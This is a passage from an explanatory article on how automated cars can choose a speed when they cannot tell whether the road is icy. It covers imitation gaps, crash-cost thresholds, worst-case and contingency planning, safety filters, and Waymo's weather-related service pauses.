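Old recordings may also show how slippery the road was. Ojala's method, FrictionMap, estimates the friction at each point along a route after the drive is finished. It uses only moments when slip exceeded 0.15 and fills the gaps with a Gaussian process. In simulation its average error was 0.05, about half that of the best method that worked during the drive. But Ojala made the simulated car brake, accelerate and steer sharply, and he expects worse results with natural driving. A careful expert on ice would hardly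 ever slip that much, so the method might fill the gap with friction values from a dry part of the route.

The brake pulse has a similar problem. Drivers who know the forecast have little reason to test their brakes, so a clone won't learn the pulse from them, and engineers would have to program it separately. They could then pass its result to the policy as an "icy" or "dry" reading, if the policy was trained on recordings with matching labels.

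## How should the car drive while it does not know?

Sensors, forecasts and experts reduce the car's uncertainty but rarely remove it, and the car still has to choose a speed. An imitator with exactly the right belief still starts fast 77% of the time, whereas a careful person who thought there was a one in five chance of ice would drive slowly every time.

### Nobody in the recordings was unsure

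The expert slowed down after a forecast of ice and otherwise drove fast. The recordings therefore show how to drive on an icy road and how to drive on a dry one, but not how to drive when the road could be either. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between an informed teacher's policy and the student's the *imitation gap*. They prove that perfect cloning gives the student

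$$\pi(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_E(a \mid s)\,\big|\,o\big],$$

the average of the teacher's policy over all the situations $s$ that give the student the same observation $o$.

Averaging good decisions can produce a bad one. In one example, an agent faces several doors. The first has a keypad and gives a reward of 1 for entering the right code, which an agent can learn by trial and error. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. A teacher who knows the good door opens it and never touches the keypad. A student that copies this teacher without knowing which door is good picks at random among the doors without keypads. With ten doors in total, its average reward is −1.56, although it could have got 1 by learning the code. Trial and error after copying the teacher may not fix this, because the student would have to find the code by chance.

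Driving slowly is a moderately good choice when the car doesn't know whether the road is icy, like the door with the keypad for the student. The car is slightly better off than the student because its recordings include slow driving, and further training can make it drive slowly more often. However, no driver in the recordings slowed down because of doubt.

Correcting the causal delusion does not fill this gap. Grislain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of problem. In the first, the imitator can solve the problem while behaving like the expert, and methods such as DAgger can work well. In the second, the imitator has to behave differently from the expert. They cite a later result by Vuorio and colleagues that closing the gap always requires prior information about the desired behaviour.

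Engineers could choose a different teacher. According to *RAIL* (2026), there is no gap if the teacher's action depends only on what the student observes. A careful driver who had not heard the forecast would nearly meet this condition. In a simulated search task, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned best from teachers whose view was closest to their own. But people judge friction poorly, so these drivers might also drive too confidently.

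The other option is to add a reward. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, trains the student on

$$L(s) = w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,L_{\text{reward}}(s).$$

In ADVISOR, an auxiliary network is trained to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The weight $w$ is close to 1 where the prediction succeeds, so the student imitates, and close to 0 where it fails, so the student learns from the reward. A car trained this way might copy the teacher's steering but learn its speed on possibly icy roads mostly by trial and error. ADVISOR beat pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a set of simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. It also needs a reward, so someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a crash.

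### How bad is a crash?

Let $b$ be the belief in ice, $q$ the chance that an obstacle appears on a stretch, $C$ the cost of a crash and $D$ the cost of the delay from driving one stretch slowly. In the icy-road example, only a fast car on ice hits the obstacle. Driving fast therefore has an expected cost of $bqC$, and driving slowly costs $D$. The car should slow down when

$$b > \frac{D}{qC}.$$

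Suppose that an obstacle appears on 1% of stretches and a crash is 10,000 times as bad as the delay. The threshold is then 0.01. With no evidence, the car's belief that the road is icy is 0.20, so it should always drive slowly. After one slip, the interventional policy still drives fast 45% of the time, while this rule never would.

The table applies these values to 1,000 stretches of road. It includes the ice detector with the error rates Hariharan and colleagues measured, both alone and paired with a second detector whose errors are independent of the first's.

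| Way of driving | Fast on ice | Slow on dry road | Expected crashes | Total cost, in delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without a memory | 154 | 184 | 1.54 | 15,630 |
| Expert | 10 | 40 | 0.10 | 1,230 |
| Fast unless the detector gives a warning | 16 | 16 | 0.16 | 1,800 |
| Always slow | 0 | 800 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fast unless either of two detectors gives a warning | 1.3 | 32 | 0.013 | 358 |

With only one detector, the rule keeps the car slow whatever the detector reports, because even without a warning the belief that the road is icy is 0.02, twice the threshold. If two detectors both give no warning, the belief falls to 0.0017 and driving fast becomes worthwhile. That figure assumes the detectors make independent errors, which is not true of two cameras that both miss black ice.

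If a crash counts as much as 10,000 delays, even the expert does worse than a car that always crawls. The expert would do better than that car if a crash counted as fewer than 7,700 delays, so the result depends heavily on a number that somebody has to choose. The figure of 10,000 is also low. If a stretch is 100 m long, each delay is 7.5 seconds, and 10,000 delays add up to about 21 hours, which is very little for a collision at over 66 km/h. If a crash counted as much as a year of delay, the threshold would be about 1 in 42,000.

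Expert drivers who know whether the road is icy reveal very little about how bad a crash is compared with a delay. They should slow down on ice if a crash is worse than 100 delays, and they can drive fast on a dry road however bad a crash is. Their choices are therefore consistent with a crash being as bad as any number of delays above 100. The right choice for a car that assigns ice a probability of 0.20 depends on whether a crash is worse than 500 delays, and at a probability of 0.01 it depends on whether a crash is worse than 10,000.

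The rule also depends on the belief being right. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a dry road, and the car drives two stretches fast before discovering the fault and discarding the readings. If the car has learned nothing from its tyres, its belief that the road is icy should return to 0.20 and it should slow down. A deluded car's belief would be 0.013 after one fast stretch, still just above the threshold, but 0.0007 after two. It therefore calculates the expected loss from driving fast as 0.07 delays, when the true figure is 20, and keeps driving fast.

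The same arithmetic gives the value of a test. At a belief of 0.20, knowing the road's condition would save 0.8 delays per stretch on average. A brake pulse at low speed causes much less delay than that, so a car that can do one safely should try it before settling for a slow trip.

### Limiting the risk, or assuming the worst

Many engineers would rather not assign a number to how bad a crash is. They can instead set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the probability of a collision and let the car drive as fast as the limit allows. In the example, the car may drive fast if $bq \le \varepsilon$. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 per stretch, the belief that the road is icy must again be at most 0.01, so the car is just as needlessly slow on dry roads.

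The engineer still has to choose $\varepsilon$ and decide how much driving it covers. A 10 km trip has 100 stretches of 100 m, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 on each stretch allows a risk of up to 1% for the trip. If the limit of 1 in 10,000 instead covers the whole trip and is divided equally among the stretches, the car may drive fast only when its belief that the road is icy is at most 0.0001. Even if three independent detectors all gave no warning, that belief would be 0.00014, so the car would crawl along all 800 dry stretches in every 1,000.

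A limit on the probability of a collision also doesn't account for consequences. Unless the engineer sets separate limits, a bump at 2 m/s counts the same as a crash at 18.5 m/s. An ambulance is also allowed no more risk than a delivery van. Minimising expected cost handles both cases, but only if someone has assigned costs to each kind of collision and to each vehicle's delay.

The car can plan for the worst plausible friction without using probabilities. It assumes a coefficient of 0.1 everywhere and drives at no more than 8.4 m/s. The engineer has to choose the lowest plausible coefficient. If it should have been 0.07, the limit would be 7.1 m/s, and a car driving at 8.4 m/s could hit the obstacle. The car also has to drive slowly on every dry stretch where it can't rule out ice, however unlikely ice may be.

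*Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* measures how much constant caution slows a car on a simulated track with several surfaces. Planners that assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0 or 0.6 throughout crashed on the first slippery section, where the coefficient was 0.3. A planner that assumed 0.3 throughout finished the lap in 202.7 seconds, 32% longer than the 153.2 seconds taken by the paper's own method, which estimated friction as it drove. The adaptive car also did not crash when friction suddenly dropped to 0.3, though that is well above the example's 0.1.

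Worst-case planning is even less practical in traffic. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances. A car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time if that car brakes as hard as it can. At 25 m/s, behind a car that can brake at up to 1 $g$, the required gap is about 40 m for a follower with good grip. If the follower can manage only 0.05 to 0.1 $g$, as on ice, the gap is 695 m. A car that always planned for ice would have to keep that gap even on a summer day, which drivers would not tolerate.

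Sometimes no following distance is large enough to prevent a collision. Koopman and colleagues imagine a steep valley with ice at the bottom, where the car in front slides up the far side and then back into the car behind. Someone also has to choose what an automated car assumes about other road users. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) concludes that the car has to make "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions, because guaranteeing safety in every situation would make it useless.

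Koopman and colleagues combine worst-case planning with beliefs about the road. They divide the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive, into many smaller domains, such as flat dry road or hills with patches of ice. Within each one, the car plans for the worst conditions that the domain allows. The car's belief about the road determines which domain applies. If temperatures are freezing after recent rain, or the car is crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, it should use a domain that allows for scattered ice, even if it has not detected any.

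This would let the car drive fast in July without an engineer having to put a number on the harm of a crash in every formula. But the car could choose the wrong domain, so someone still has to decide how unlikely ice must be before the car may use the dry-road domain. This is the same threshold as before. Koopman and colleagues leave the full mathematics of that choice to future work.

A car can also avoid some needless slowness by preparing for ice without assuming it is there. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) describes a controller that repeatedly computes two plans. One follows the desired path on the expected surface, and the other keeps the car on the road if the surface turns out to be ice. Both plans must begin with the same command, so the car can still follow the emergency plan after carrying out that command.

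They argue that worst-case planning is too cautious for ordinary roads, while minimising expected cost requires a probability distribution for friction, which may not exist. Their method requires an engineer to name the emergency in advance.

Alsterda and colleagues tested the two-plan controller on a Volkswagen GTI taking a left turn at 5 m/s. The expected surface was snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and the emergency plan allowed for ice, at 0.10. On snow, the car swung a little wide and turned in early to make the curve gentler, a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. On polished ice, with an ordinary controller that followed the centre of the lane, the car lost control and slid off the course until it reached snow. With the two-plan controller, it went only 20 cm over the edge. The controller could only steer, because a separate system set the speed, and Alsterda and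 colleagues acknowledge that slowing down may have been the simplest solution. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) tests a later version on a full-size car with an obstacle that suddenly appears.

On a uniform road, an emergency plan that relies on braking limits the example car to the same 8.4 m/s as worst-case planning, because the ice could already be under the wheels. The emergency plan allows higher speeds when the car knows where ice might begin. On a dry road that leads to a possibly frozen bridge, the car could hold 20 m/s until about 35 m before the bridge, then brake to about 8 m/s by the time it arrived. At every point it could still stop for an obstacle 40 m ahead.

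### A second system that can overrule the first

Engineers can enforce any of these rules without changing the learned policy by adding a separate safety layer that checks each command. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes three designs. A *shield* rejects or replaces an unsafe command, a *safety filter* changes the command as little as possible, and *runtime assurance* hands control to a trusted backup when the car leaves the conditions its main controller can handle.

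A simple filter for the icy road would cap the speed at the highest value from which the car can stop within its sight distance $d$:

$$v_{\max} = -\mu g t + \sqrt{(\mu g t)^2 + 2\mu g d}.$$

If the filter assumes a friction coefficient of 0.1, it reduces the clone's commanded speed from 20 m/s to 8.4 m/s. If it assumes 0.8, the cap is 21.4 m/s, so it leaves the command unchanged, and on the example's ice the car hits the obstacle at 18.5 m/s. Even 0.3, which sounds cautious, allows 13.9 m/s, and the car would still hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

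Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, built a more capable filter for keeping a car on a track. A neural network estimates

$$V(z) = \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\min_{t}\,\ell(z_t),$$

where $z$ is the car's present state, $z_t$ its state $t$ seconds later, and $\ell$ the distance to the nearest edge. The value is the smallest distance the car will have to spare over the next 12 seconds if it makes the best possible control inputs $u$ against the worst disturbances $d$. A positive value means that the car can still stay on the track. The network takes the friction coefficient as an input, so one network can cover many surfaces.

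At each moment the filter checks 129 possible commands, including the driver's own. It keeps those that stop $V$ from falling too quickly or below zero, and applies the one closest to the driver's command. If none qualifies, a recovery policy takes over. Sahin and colleagues tested the filter on a full-size car and told a professional driver to drive off the track. The filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time, often reversing the steering near the edge, and the car stayed on the track in every session.

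Those tests took place on dry pavement with a good estimate of its friction. In simulation, Sahin and colleagues also gave the filter wrong friction values. It still worked with errors of about 0.1 but soon failed as they grew larger. When the true friction coefficient was 0.72 and the filter used 0.92, the car left the track in 73% of trials. Overestimating grip makes the filter intervene less, because its calculations rely on a recovery that the tyres can't provide.

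Assuming too little grip was also unsafe. With the same true friction and an assumed value of 0.52, the car left the track in 17% of trials. At a true friction of 0.92, the failure rate was 40% when the assumed value was 0.2 too low and 43% when it was 0.2 too high. In the icy-road example, underestimating friction only slows the car down, but in a curve, commands designed for a slippery road can take a car with more grip off course.

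These errors are small compared with the 0.7 difference in friction between the example's dry road and its ice. But the network's training covered friction coefficients only down to 0.4, and each calculation assumes that friction stays constant for 12 seconds, so this kind of filter would need further testing before anyone could trust it on a frozen bridge.

The filter also needs its own source of information. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter can fail along with the planner if both rely on the same faulty camera images, map or internal state. If the filter takes its friction value from a clone that treats its own speed as evidence of a dry road, then after two fast stretches the filter will use a dry-road value and allow high speed on the third.

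### Winter service and its limits

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes its winter preparations in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). The company reports driving tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and testing in simulation and on closed courses what happens when a car loses traction on ice. It says its system can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. The cars also share the weather conditions they detect with the rest of the city's fleet.

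This combination of methods could help on ice, but the post gives no figure for how often the system misses ice. Waymo also says that it sets guidelines for when its cars operate, based on local conditions, so the remedy when conditions are bad enough is to keep the cars off the road.

An ice storm in Atlanta in January 2026 tested such guidelines. Forecasters expected up to an inch of ice, and officials asked drivers to stay off the roads. The day before the ice storm warning took effect, Waymo had made no changes to its service but said it was watching the conditions and would adjust, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). May Mobility, whose vans carried a standby operator, said it would suspend service if necessary. The article appeared before the storm, so it shows what the companies planned but not how their cars handled ice.

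Floods later in 2026 provide better evidence of what can go wrong. Like ice, floodwater can look less dangerous than it is. In April, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the American road safety regulator confirmed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles after the incident. In May, at least one car stalled in deep water in Atlanta, and Waymo paused service in six cities. It said it was also limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur, which amounts to shrinking the operational design domain.

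The problem returned in November, when the next winter's storms began. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes cars that could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams before Waymo paused the service. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that five days later, with more storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, the company announced a pause in advance. Pausing in advance applies the forecast to the whole fleet, so no car has to detect the danger on the road.

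The same approach would work for ice, but the boundary of the operational design domain has to depend on something observable, such as temperature. If an operator excluded only icy roads, a car that can't detect black ice couldn't detect that it had left the domain. Suppose again that all the icy stretches in the example are below freezing, along with a quarter of the dry ones. Stopping service below freezing would avoid all 200 icy stretches in 1,000, but it would also cancel service on 200 dry ones.

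Conditions can also change during a trip. Koopman and colleagues propose defining "defensive" domains for a car that is outside its intended conditions. In most of them, the car would make a safe manoeuvre such as coming to a stop. This is an engineering proposal, not a legal requirement. Stopping on ice also has risks. A car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle for the next one, so it would be safer to continue at 8 m/s to somewhere off the road.
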